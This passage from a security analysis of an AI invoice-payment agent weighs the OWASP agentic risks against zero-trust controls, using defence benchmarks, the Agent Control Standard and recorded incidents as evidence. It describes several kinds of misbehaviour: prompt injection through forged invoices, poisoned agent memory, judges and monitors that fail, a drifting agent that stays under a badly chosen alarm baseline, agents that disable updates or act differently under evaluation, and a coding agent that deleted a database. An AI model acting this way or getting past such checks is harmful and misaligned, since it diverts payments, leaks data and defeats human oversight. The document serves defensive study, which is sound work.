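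The detection delay grows with the interval between checks, and reached five seconds when AEGIS checked every ten seconds. With a check every second, the median amount of data sent before detection was between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That is a very good result for a research cluster where the concern is losing terabytes of data. But a payment order could fit into 519 bytes, so the manufacturer would need a check that runs before the request is sent.

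Li and colleagues' tests measure how AEGIS responds once an attack has compromised an agent. They don't measure how often a real agent would fall for the planted text, and the paper doesn't name a language model used in the tests. To catch all four attacks in the controlled test, AEGIS needed signatures that are switched off by default. A profile that listed only permitted file paths caught none of them.

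### Fixed rules in a simulated bank

The test closest to the invoice agent's situation uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary tasks in a simulated bank, office, travel service or messaging system. The researchers plant an attacker's instructions in what the agent reads, then inspect the simulated system to see whether the agent completed its task and whether the attack succeeded.

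Yu and colleagues combined 16 banking tasks with nine attack goals and ran every combination twice. The agent used a 26-billion-parameter model that a company could run on its own machines. They compared their rules against no defence and against Progent, a system in which a language model writes new permissions for each task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
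|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

The zero includes only the attacker's own goals, not the eight payments diverted to known payees. The fall in useful work from 79.2% to 70.8% is less certain than the table suggests, because it is based on only 16 tasks. Its statistical range runs from a loss of about 21 percentage points to a gain of about 2.

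All 16 of Progent's failures came from requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't specify the recipient's account. Permissions derived from such a request can't restrict the recipient, so the attacker's account number passed the check. NOMOS took its rule from the bank's written policy, which applied however the user phrased the request.

In one task, the same rule made NOMOS refuse a genuine payment as well as the attacker's. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the correct account number appeared only in that file. An invoice from a new supplier presents the same problem. Unlike the simulated bank's customer, the manufacturer can have a person enter the new supplier in the accounting system first, which gives the rule a reliable record to check.

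On AgentDojo's other three groups of tasks, at most 3.6% of attacks succeeded. In the travel group, one attacker's goal needed no tool call, so the rules had nothing to block. Also in that group, a rule looser than the policy behind it let through one calendar entry. With a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, the rules again stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but the agent paid a known payee in 11 of 140 attacked runs.

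Fixed rules also helped when nobody was attacking. In a simulation of airline customer service, 66.3% of the undefended agent's tool calls that changed something violated the written policy, compared with 2.6% when the rules were in place. The agent also completed more of its tasks with the rules. A company may therefore notice this benefit before anyone attacks its agent.

Yu and colleagues designed NOMOS and also ran the comparison, and they could reproduce only the automatic version of Progent. Progent's developers report much better results with a different model. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. The gap shows how much the results depend on the model that writes the permissions.

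### Cheaper defences

AgentDojo comes with several simple defences. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates their results from existing logs for 76 tasks. An undefended agent completed 67.1% of these tasks when there was no attack.

Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart, still let 40.2% of attacks succeed. Repeating the user's request after the agent has read new material reduced that to 25.4% and raised task completion to 82.9%, perhaps because the reminder also helps an agent that has lost track of its task. A classifier that looks for prompt injection let through only 7.9% of attacks, but the agent then completed 42.1% of its ordinary tasks.

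The best of these defences is a tool filter, which is close to least privilege. Before the agent starts, a model reads the task and chooses which tools the agent will have. With the filter, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed 69.7% of its ordinary tasks, about the same as without a defence. The filter works well when the attack needs a tool that the task doesn't, so it would help the manufacturer when the clerk only asks the agent to look up a purchase order. When she asks it to pay an invoice, the filter has to allow the payment tool, which is the same tool the forged-invoice attack needs.

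The paper's more detailed permissions did a few percentage points better against attacks than the simple tool filter. That estimate comes from recorded runs, which don't show whether a blocked agent would have found another way to do the task or cause the damage. For this reason, the paper doesn't claim that its permissions are better than the filter.

### Judges that don't give a clear answer

A judge's verdict has to reach the software that blocks the call. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) uses 27 attack goals from AgentDojo to test a design in which an audit flags suspicious plans and the software acts on the flags. With this defence, attacks against agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku succeeded 2.5% of the time.

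Attacks against Grok-4 succeeded 47.3% of the time with the defence, down from 76.8% without it. The audit raised flags in a form that the software couldn't interpret, so the software didn't act on them. On the researchers' own tasks, the same model let through only 0.9% of attacks, so a company that tested only on those tasks would have had no warning of this failure.

Singh and Srinivasa had a related problem when they used a model as judge in an 80-run test. The judge failed in 12 runs, which they left unscored. A payment gateway must still pay or refuse when its judge fails, and rule 4 of the manufacturer's policy requires it to refuse.

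### Approved destinations and unapproved contents

Singh and Srinivasa's main experiments show how two sensible controls can work badly together. Their agent works on small programming tasks, some of which require it to upload a report to an approved service. The attacker plants text that tells the agent to send a secret to the same service. Singh and Srinivasa ran 110 tests in a pilot and 300 in a larger set, and measured harm by checking what the service had received and which files had changed.

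A strict sandbox with no network connection prevented all the harm tested for. It also blocked every legitimate upload, so the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in the pilot and 12 of 24 in the larger set. Adding a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sends approved requests on the agent's behalf, let the legitimate reports through again. It also let secrets out, because it checked each request's destination but not its contents.

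Their next version blocked any message that contained a complete line from a sensitive file. All harmless uploads still worked, but two attacks in the larger set succeeded by sending only part of a line. In a small separate test, they allowed only messages that exactly matched an approved text. That blocked both attacks, but it also blocked two harmless messages with slightly different formatting. Ignoring formatting differences let the harmless messages through and still blocked the attacks, although this last result comes from only four runs.

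The manufacturer's proxy for the bank key is the same kind of mediator, so it also has to check contents. Payments are relatively easy to check this way, because a list of approved payees and amounts is much easier to write than a definition of a harmless report.

Singh and Srinivasa, who work for Suprep AI Labs, wrote the tasks themselves and had used them before. Their main experiments tested only one locally run model and did not include attackers who adapt to the defence. They also note that a log can record a request as blocked while the same information arrives by another route. The manufacturer should therefore compare its gateway's log with the bank's statements.

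### Attackers who know the defence

AgentDojo's standard attacks use a fixed set of planted instructions, which is an easier test than an attacker who keeps rewording an email until it works. Good results against these attacks are therefore weak evidence that a classifier or a judge would stop someone who had studied it.

One way to test the checks is to assume that the attacker already controls the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this by inserting a harmful tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of task and attack, so the result depends mainly on the controls outside the model. The paper traces four of the failures (22%) to a missing entry in the policy, so an attacker who can't influence the rules could still look for gaps in them.

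This test also suits the payment gateway. The manufacturer could skip the white text and have a tester send the gateway the worst requests that the agent's credentials allow. The tester would find that Request A fails and Request B succeeds, without having to fool a model.

Test results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports two attack success rates for the same runs. One uses AgentDojo's own scoring, and the other counts an attack as failed if the policy denied every identifiable tool call towards the attacker's goal. A buyer comparing two products' attack success rates needs to know which definition each vendor used.

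### The Agent Control Standard

All these checks need a way to interrupt the agent at the right moment, and agent platforms differ in how they allow this. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is an attempt to make interruption work the same way everywhere. Its stated purpose is to define how platforms expose hooks and how organisations can enforce safety policies through them. ACS launched on 27 May 2026, about three months before OWASP announced the standard's donation.

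A hook is a point at which the agent's software pauses and requests a decision from another program, which the standard calls a Guardian Agent. According to the Agent Control Standard project's launch announcement, hooks fire when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to action, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. The guardian can allow, deny or modify the action. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) adds two more responses, asking about the action and deferring it. Both could suit a change of bank details that is waiting for the manager's telephone call.

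The hooks are one of three parts. The other two are a common format for logging what agents do and an inventory of each agent's models, tools and other components, updated as they change. The inventory would help with the supply chain risks under ASI04, since it could show that the manufacturer's currency converter had changed overnight.

OWASP's *Supported hooks* describes in more detail a very similar design, the Agent Observability Standard, which appears to be an earlier version. Before each tool call, the agent's software sends the guardian the tool's identifier and inputs, the agent's name, version and instructions, and the agent's stated reason for the call. In one example, a payments agent is about to save a company's bank account number in its memory, and the guardian can block it. The manufacturer could use that hook to enforce a rule against saving bank details in memory.

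The stated reason may be unreliable because the model writes it. A hijacked agent could wrongly state that it is paying an overdue invoice as requested. Another hook sends the guardian the result of each tool call before the agent uses it, so a guardian that keeps those results can detect that the agent has just read a stranger's PDF without relying on the stated reason. NOMOS similarly takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages.

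The standard defines the query sent to the guardian and the possible replies, but leaves the policy to whoever writes the guardian. It relies on the agent's platform to fire the hook and follow the reply. According to a copy of the Agent Control Standard project's README, version 0.1 is a public preview, and a sample guardian is planned for version 1. Support for denying and modifying requests within MCP itself, and within A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, is not due until version 3.

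Fogel writes that a simple deployment can adopt only a small mandatory core. Tracking the origin of data is an optional layer, so a product could meet the standard without it, and the manufacturer should ask whether it is included before buying. Fogel works for Pillar Security, and Zenity staff coordinate the project. Both companies sell security for agents. Neither Fogel's post nor the launch announcement includes measurements of how many attacks the standard stops or how much delay it adds.

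Microsoft has published a separate *Agent Control Specification*, also abbreviated ACS. Microsoft argues that general policy engines give reliable answers to structured questions but don't specify when to consult them during an agent's work. The specification defines those points, which include before and after each tool call. Its checking software keeps no memory that could affect later decisions, so the agent's software has to supply all the relevant information each time. For example, a rule about recently changed bank details works only if that information includes the date of the change.

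If the checking software itself fails, Microsoft's specification requires it to deny the request. If it failed at two in the morning, the manufacturer's remaining invoices for that night would go unpaid until someone arrived at work. That delay is usually acceptable when the alternative is to pay them unchecked.

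## Which OWASP risks do zero-trust controls cover, and which do they leave open?

A gateway that refuses every payment it can't evaluate protects the manufacturer's money, but most of the ten OWASP risks aren't mainly about payments. For each risk, the manufacturer needs to know whether zero trust would stop the failure, reduce the harm or make no difference.

The closest thing to an official answer is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to align their controls for agents with existing security frameworks, including NIST's zero-trust publication, and recommend OWASP's work for threat modelling. But they arrange their advice by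 the stages of a system's life, from design to operation, and don't use the ASI codes, so readers can't look up ASI06 and find the zero-trust controls that apply to it.

### The ten risks against zero-trust controls

In the table below, "prevents" means the failure doesn't happen in its usual form if the company sets up the controls properly. "Limits" means the failure can still happen but does less harm or is detected sooner. All ten marks are judgements, because the agencies recommend controls without grading them. The last column shows whether published advice pairs the same controls with the same kind of failure.

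| Risk | Zero-trust controls that bear on it | Effect | Source of the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | Least privilege, a decision on each request | Limits | Judgement, from what Rose and colleagues say about stolen credentials |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Least privilege, a decision on each request | Limits | Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Separate identities, least privilege, short sessions | Prevents | OWASP, Australian Cyber Security Centre |
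| ASI04 Supply chain | Inventory, integrity monitoring | Limits | Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| ASI05 Code execution | Sandboxing, segmentation | Limits | Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| ASI06 Memory poisoning | Access rules on the memory, checks on later requests | Limits | Judgement |
| ASI07 Communication between agents | Authenticated and protected connections | Prevents | PointGuard AI, Australian Cyber Security Centre |
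| ASI08 Cascading failures | Segmentation, closing connections | Limits | Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| ASI09 Human trust | None that improves the person's judgement | Doesn't touch | Judgement |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Least privilege, monitoring, revocation | Limits | Australian Cyber Security Centre |

ASI03 and ASI07 get the strongest mark because they are largely failures of authentication and authorisation, the two areas where Rose and colleagues say zero trust applies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a customer-support agent that receives broad access once, at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps using the old approval to reach account-management functions. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh access decision on each request could have stopped the attack early.

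For ASI03, zero-trust controls remove authority the agent shouldn't have, but they don't prevent misuse of the authority it needs. For ASI07, they stop forged, altered and replayed messages, but not false messages from a hijacked agent.

Tool misuse (ASI02) gets the weaker mark because, although a gateway can refuse a tool or an input, some harmful calls look exactly like useful ones. Supply chain risk (ASI04) is similar. The agencies warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's. They also warn that agents more often choose tools whose descriptions are written to persuade. A list of approved tools deals with both problems, but it doesn't help if a tool was already malicious when someone approved it.

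Running applications in separate compartments on a device only partly addresses code execution (ASI05). Rose and colleagues describe this control mainly as a way to protect approved applications from a compromised machine, whereas ASI05 requires protecting the machine from code that the agent has written. The design still helps, because the gateway would refuse requests from a stray script, as it does from any program outside the approved compartments. But the script could delete files in its own compartment without making a request.

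Cascading failures (ASI08) may involve no forbidden request. In the agencies' scenario, a small flaw makes a group of agents repeatedly plan the same work until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. Segmentation keeps the failure from reaching every system, but it doesn't correct the invented results.

These marks depend on having a gateway close to each resource. Rose and colleagues also allow one gateway to guard a group of systems, which suits old software that can't communicate with a gateway of its own, but they note that subjects may then see resources they have no right to use. If the manufacturer put accounting and payroll behind one such gateway, an agent with access to one might also see the other, so a "limits" mark would indicate weaker protection.

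### Why a hijacked agent passes the checks

Rose and colleagues expect zero trust to keep a compromised account away from resources outside its normal business. But they concede that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still reach anything the account is authorized to access. In their example, someone with a human resources employee's credentials and company device may still be able to open the employee database.

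A hijacked agent resembles that account, except that the fraudster doesn't have to steal anything. The reasoning takes four steps:

1. The policy engine decides from the subject's identity, its machine, its behaviour, the resource it wants and the conditions on that resource.
2. Planted text changes what the agent tries to do. It leaves the agent's identity, machine and permissions as they were.
3. An agent is useful only if the engine approves some of its requests.
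4. If the attacker's goal needs only requests that look like those, the engine approves them too.

This holds even when the configuration is correct. It would not hold if the approved requests were so narrow that none of them could help an attacker.

A gateway that grants an agent only the rights it shares with the person instructing it can sometimes prevent misuse of the agent's access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to almost any file on the company's devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. Such a gateway would have blocked the deletion.

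The forged invoice is harder because the fraudster has no identity for the gateway to check. The gateway sees an agent working for a clerk, and both have the right to pay suppliers. The manufacturer could count the sender of the PDF as a third party, using the same rule about overlapping rights that limits delegated tokens:

permitted = agent's rights ∩ clerk's rights ∩ sender's rights

A stranger has no rights in the accounting system, so no rights are left and the fraud fails. Every genuine invoice also fails, because suppliers have no rights there either. To pay genuine invoices, the company has to let strangers' text influence some payments, and it needs a business rule to decide which ones.

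Narrower permissions do cap the loss. With the manager's key, the agent can order any number of payments of up to €20,000. If a hijack lasted through a night of 60 invoices and produced one payment for each, the worst case would be:

60 × €20,000 = €1,200,000

If the gateway also limits payments to the open purchase orders, which total €300,000, the worst-case loss falls to that amount. If the gateway pays only accounts that have been on record for 90 days, the fraudster probably gets nothing, though the company could still pay for goods that never arrive.

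Even then, the attacker has hijacked the agent. The agent could still mark a genuine invoice as disputed or email one supplier's prices to another, if its permissions allow. ASI01 is therefore rated "limits" rather than "prevents", however good the payment rules are.

Monitoring might catch some of what the permissions let through. Rose and colleagues expect that an engine that considers past behaviour will notice unusual access faster than a traditional network would. They also predict that attackers will target accounts with rights to the resources they want, such as payment systems, which would make the invoice agent an obvious target.

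The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are less optimistic about detection. In their main scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and other agents trust its output. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions are recorded under a trusted agent's name.

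The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler solution, or dropping a low-value process, would carry less risk. By that standard, the manufacturer shouldn't let its agent order payments at all. Many companies will find this too strict, but it is consistent with the four steps above. The company can choose which requests the agent may make, even if the gateway can't tell a hijacked request from a genuine one.

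### Poisoned memory

Access control can prevent memory poisoning (ASI06) when someone other than the agent tries to write the false entry, because an enforcement point in front of the agent's memory can block the change. It doesn't help when the agent writes the entry itself, as it did with the note about the false bank change, because the agent needs write access to keep notes.

Withdrawing access at the end of a session doesn't erase what the agent has saved. If the agent saved a false note and relies on it in a later session, the usual evidence about that later session still shows nothing wrong.

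Integrity checks don't solve the problem of poisoned memory either. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. An agent with a poisoned memory can still pass this check, because the false note is data, not code. The company could also take a digital fingerprint of the memory, but the fingerprint would change whenever the agent saved anything, and a change wouldn't show which note was false.

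The agencies advise logging an agent's use of its memory and keeping earlier versions of a system so that it can be rolled back. These measures are more useful afterwards. Once someone noticed the problem, an investigator could find the task that produced the note and restore the memory from before that task, but the agent would lose whatever it had correctly learned since.

ASI06 is still rated "limits" because of the check just before the payment. If the gateway compares the receiving account with the supplier's record, it will refuse a request that uses a false account number from memory. A subtler note in memory, such as one stating that a certain supplier's invoices never need a second look, would get past the account check because the resulting payment request would be entirely normal.

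### People who trust the agent too much

In a zero-trust design, a person's approval counts as evidence for allowing a request. When the manager approves a change of bank details, the engine can verify that the approval came from her, on a well-maintained company laptop, after a proper login, but not that she understood the change. If the agent has misled her, her approval makes the engine more likely to allow a bad request.

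Approval screens can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of a button that offers to update a customer record but directly changes a production database. In another example, a request to schedule follow-up emails conceals the use of five tools, one of which queries 50,000 customer records. When several agents work together, each may show only its own part of the sequence, so that no screen shows the whole. These are illustrations from a threat-modelling exercise.

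An access rule can counter one threat in their catalogue. Some approval systems carry out a request if nobody answers in time. An attacker can submit a request on Friday with a two-hour limit, and the system will carry it out before anyone reviews it on Monday. A gateway that refuses requests when time runs out prevents this. A payment limit also still applies after the manager approves a request, provided her approval can't override it. Neither measure helps her judge the request, so the table marks ASI09 as the only untouched risk.

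The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners rely heavily on approval of agents' actions. They say designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, not the agent. This stops a hijacked agent from skipping the manager who approves its actions, but the agent can still mislead her. The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. If those agents have all read the same forged PDF, their agreement gives her little evidence that the action is safe.

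### Rogue agents

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners use "rogue agents" more narrowly than OWASP, to mean compromised agents that cause trouble across a group, for instance by spreading false information. They use "specification gaming" for one kind of misbehaviour that involves no attacker, in which an agent achieves its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. For example, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running might disable security updates because they require reboots.

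Access control prevents that shortcut if the agent has no right to change the update settings. It doesn't prevent the invoice agent from overlooking small mismatches to shorten its queue, because that agent already has the right to decide whether an invoice matches its purchase order as part of its job.

Monitoring can miss a change that is slow enough. Say the agent overlooks 2% of mismatches in the first month, and half a percentage point more each month after that. The company sets an alarm to sound in any month when the rate reaches twice the average of the previous three. The alarm never sounds, because the average rises with the rate, and by the thirteenth month the agent is overlooking 8%. An alarm set at twice the first month's rate would have sounded in the fifth month, at 4%. Zero trust provides the records for either comparison, but someone has to choose the right baseline.

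The agencies also recommend comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved version before it acts. This could reveal that an attacker has rewritten a goal. But the drifting invoice agent still has the exact goal that the manager gave it, so the comparison would not detect the drift. Testing may not reveal it either, because agents may behave differently under evaluation, as the agencies warn.

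Zero trust helps more once someone has noticed the problem, because the company can then refuse the agent's requests at the gateway without the agent's cooperation. If the company has also followed the agencies' advice to keep agents from writing to the logs, the agent can't remove the evidence. I classify this coverage as "limits" because these measures shorten the incident and make it easier to investigate.

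### What zero trust requires beyond the ten risks

Some of NIST's requirements concern everything around the agent, and these tend to have no entry of their own on the OWASP list.

Asset inventory is the first of them. Rose and colleagues point to a US government programme for finding out what is connected to an agency's network, who is using it, what is happening on it and how the agency protects its data. The users include software that may act autonomously. Rose and colleagues also single out "shadow IT", systems that an organisation owns but doesn't manage like its other systems. An agent that the manufacturer's sales team set up without telling anyone would be a modern example.

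OWASP's guidance comes close to this under ASI04, where Sotiropoulos recommends inventories of the components in an AI system. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, also links its product's ability to find agents to that entry in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*. But an inventory of the invoice agent's components won't reveal the sales team's agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are more explicit in asking organizations to keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent that isn't in it.

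Device posture, the state of the machine that makes a request, has even less of a counterpart in the OWASP list. None of the ten entries specifically covers an attacker who breaks into the server an agent runs on. ASI05 covers the reverse, where code from the agent escapes into the machine. Someone who controlled the manufacturer's server could replace the agent's program or copy its token without needing white text in a PDF. Under NIST's fifth tenet, the engine could refuse requests from a server with known vulnerabilities. Attestation could expose the replaced program, but not necessarily the copied token.

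The more serious gap is at the decision point. OWASP's guidance on ASI03 calls for a central policy engine, which gives attackers a new target. Rose and colleagues warn that someone who can edit the engine's rules may make unapproved changes or mistakes. An attacker who compromises the policy administrator could open connections that the company's policy forbids. Rose and colleagues tell organisations to monitor both components and log every configuration change for audit.

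The tool that holds the policies also needs protection, because an attacker who reads them can see which accounts are worth attacking. At the manufacturer, the attacker would see that the invoice agent can order payments. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the policies, because a hijacked agent could then remove the 90-day rule and pay the fraudster. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that agents must not modify their own privileges.

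An attacker might also disable the decision point. Rose and colleagues note that resources can't connect to one another without its permission, so a flood of traffic or a fault at a cloud provider could halt a whole organisation. They suggest running the enforcement components in several locations, which they say reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. They also warn that if a vendor stores policies in its own format, a customer may find it extremely expensive to switch vendors after a security failure.

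These gaps are understandable, since ten entries can't repeat all of ordinary security practice. But a company that addressed only ASI01 to ASI10 could carefully restrict its invoice agent and still let half the IT department edit its policy engine.

### How the published frameworks compare

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners divide agent risks into five groups. Matching these groups to the OWASP codes requires interpretation, but most of the overlap is clear.

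| Group in the joint guidance | Example from the guidance | Closest OWASP entries |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent with far too much access | ASI03 |
| Design and configuration | An old approval that still works after conditions change | ASI03, ASI04 |
| Behaviour | An agent that disables updates to avoid reboots | ASI01, ASI02, ASI10 |
| Structure | Agents that accept one another's invented results | ASI02, ASI04, ASI07, ASI08, ASI10 |
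| Accountability | A wrong payment that nobody can trace to one agent | ASI03 in part |

The agencies give accountability its own section, while OWASP covers part of it under borrowed credentials. The joint guidance has no section on code execution (ASI05), poisoned memory (ASI06) or misplaced human trust (ASI09). The agencies mention malicious scripts and memory in passing, but say much less about agents misleading the people who approve their actions. This is a weakness because the guidance leaves so many decisions to a person.

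The guidance is closest to NIST where it tells organisations to verify identity and authorisation continuously, using a central policy decision point for each request. It also recommends measures beyond access control, including filters for prompt injection, training against attacks and checks on what agents produce. The agencies say that MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications both concentrate on the model and may miss attacks specific to agents. They include OWASP's agentic list, published five months before the guidance, under further reading.

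OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, dated 10 November 2026, is a guide for people who build and defend single agents or groups of agents. It covers secure architectures, identity and access controls, runtime protection, supply chains and testing. These subjects overlap with NIST's architecture more than the names of the ten risks do. After using the list to decide which risks to worry about, the manufacturer could use the guide to help decide what to build.

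In a response to a NIST request for information, written for an organisation called Crew Scaler, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 AI security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, grouped into nine categories. They rated each framework on a three-point scale for each threat and treated an average of 2 as the minimum to expect. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative came first overall, with 65.3%, and also led on system design. A toolkit from the US defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office led on development and operation.

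The score of 65.3% looks odd beside another of Nguyen and colleagues' findings, that no framework reaches majority coverage of any single category. The likely explanation is the scale. If it runs from 1 to 3, then 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96 out of 3, just below their minimum. A framework that covered nothing would still score 33%. Counting from the bottom of the scale instead gives:

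(1.96 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.48

On that reading, OWASP's initiative covers a little under half of what the researchers looked for, the best result of the 16.

The frameworks were weakest on non-determinism, with an average of 1.231. An agent can respond differently to the same input, so a successful test doesn't guarantee that the next run will succeed. Data leakage was second weakest, at 1.340. Five individual threats weren't covered by any framework. An access decision does little about non-determinism, and it can help with data leakage only if the agent isn't authorized to send data to the destination.

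These scores deserve some caution. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, and one professional with an Nvidia certificate in agentic AI did the initial expert review. They deliberately focused on threats that differ from those facing a single AI model, so the scores are less relevant to an invoice agent that works alone. They measured whether a framework addresses a threat, not whether its advice works. OWASP's initiative has also published several documents, so its score isn't necessarily a score for the Top 10.

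Vendors' coverage claims have the same weakness, and vendors also have a commercial motive. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* explains how the company's Prisma AIRS product protects against the classes of threat. The company says elsewhere that continuous monitoring helps "detect and prevent" tool misuse and privilege abuse, but does not say how often it does each. NeuralTrust, another security company, says that it tests agents against all ten risks before deployment but claims runtime controls only for ASI01 to ASI09. That excludes rogue agents (ASI10), which is at least a plausible limit.

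The manufacturer could ask a vendor to demonstrate what "coverage" means for one risk, such as ASI06. The manufacturer could plant a false bank account in a test agent's memory, delete the email that carried it, and then send a genuine invoice. The product might block the false memory entry, block the later payment, or only record both.

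## What do recorded incidents show about both frameworks?

Recorded incidents are messier than the planned attacks in vendor demonstrations, and nobody can rerun an incident with a single control changed. Any claim that zero trust would have stopped one, including every such claim in the last column of this table, is therefore a counterfactual judgement.

| Incident | OWASP codes | Most relevant zero-trust control | Was it in place? | Judged effect if it had worked |
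|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak: one email could extract data from Microsoft's Copilot | ASI01 | Narrower access to the user's data | No | Reduced |
| Salesloft Drift: a thief used a chat agent's tokens | ASI03, ASI04 | Tokens that work only from the agent's own servers | No | Prevented |
| postmark-mcp: an MCP server turned malicious | ASI04 | Review of each new version | Not for users who updated unchecked | Reduced |
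| LiteLLM: attackers published poisoned versions | ASI04 | Short-lived credentials, separate build environments | No | Prevented |
| Replit: a coding agent deleted a database | ASI10 | No right to delete production data | No | Prevented |
| Hugging Face: OpenAI's agents broke in during tests | ASI03, ASI05, ASI07, ASI10 | Segmentation and least privilege | In part | Reduced |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues link EchoLeak to ASI01, and Sotiropoulos uses the Replit case to illustrate ASI10. The other codes are also judgements. The six cases are different kinds of incident, so counting them can't show which failures are common.

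### EchoLeak and the limits of access decisions

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a worker's emails and files. In January 2025, the research firm Aim Labs told Microsoft that an attacker could extract that data with a single email. Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended version of a familiar attack, in which planted instructions make an assistant collect private data and add it to the address of a link. In the familiar version, the data goes to the attacker's server when the user clicks the link, but EchoLeak worked without a click.

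*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, explains that the attack evaded Microsoft's existing classifier for injected instructions and its filter for links.

A fresh access decision for each document would probably have changed nothing, because Copilot was reading only what its user was allowed to read. Narrower access would have reduced the possible leak, since the attacker could extract only what the assistant could reach. An enforcement point on outgoing requests might have prevented the leak altogether, although the link filter was a rough version of that control and failed to stop it.

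Microsoft says no attacker obtained user data this way, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the attack was possible, but not a basis for estimating how often anyone tries it.

Willison calls the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes the "Agents Rule of Two", which Meta based on the trifecta. Under this rule, an agent may have two of the three properties without human approval, but not all three.

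The invoice agent has all three properties. It reads the company's accounts and strangers' emails, and it can send text to an outsider, even through the reference line of a payment. Under Meta's rule, the manager would have to stay involved.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, an attacker took data from companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used Drift's OAuth tokens from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems.

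Google told the press that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). That number may include companies that had connected Drift but lost nothing.

The Drift incident is mainly a case of ASI03, because the thief didn't have to deceive a language model and the tokens would have been just as useful if Drift had been an ordinary program. It also loosely fits ASI04, because the customers were exposed through an outside supplier.

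This case suits NIST's architecture best of the six. Location is poor evidence of whether an agent has been hijacked, but a thief with a copied token usually works from a different place than the token's owner. Larsen and colleagues list 20 network addresses linked to the attack, 18 of which belong to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The attacker's requests also carried unusual software names, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's servers would have blocked these requests, unless the attacker had also taken over the servers.

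Short-lived access tokens alone would barely have slowed the attacker, who also held refresh tokens and could have used them to get new access tokens. The access ended on 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift access and refresh token.

Least privilege did limit one part of the damage. On 9 August, the attacker used tokens from Drift's email integration to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for accounts connected to Drift, so the attacker couldn't move on to colleagues' mailboxes. The attacker also deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived, and customers could still check what data had been taken.

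### Two poisoned packages

In the Drift case the credentials were stolen from a supplier. In the next two cases, the customers installed the harmful code themselves.

Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions, which built a good reputation, and then added one line of code that sent users' data out.

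Approving the package once would not have protected anyone, and pinning works only if somebody reviews every update. A reviewer who compares two versions side by side can fairly easily spot an added line. A list of permitted destinations would have helped if the new line sent data to a new address, but not if it used a service the tool already used. "Reduced" seems a fair judgement, because many companies would have approved the update anyway.

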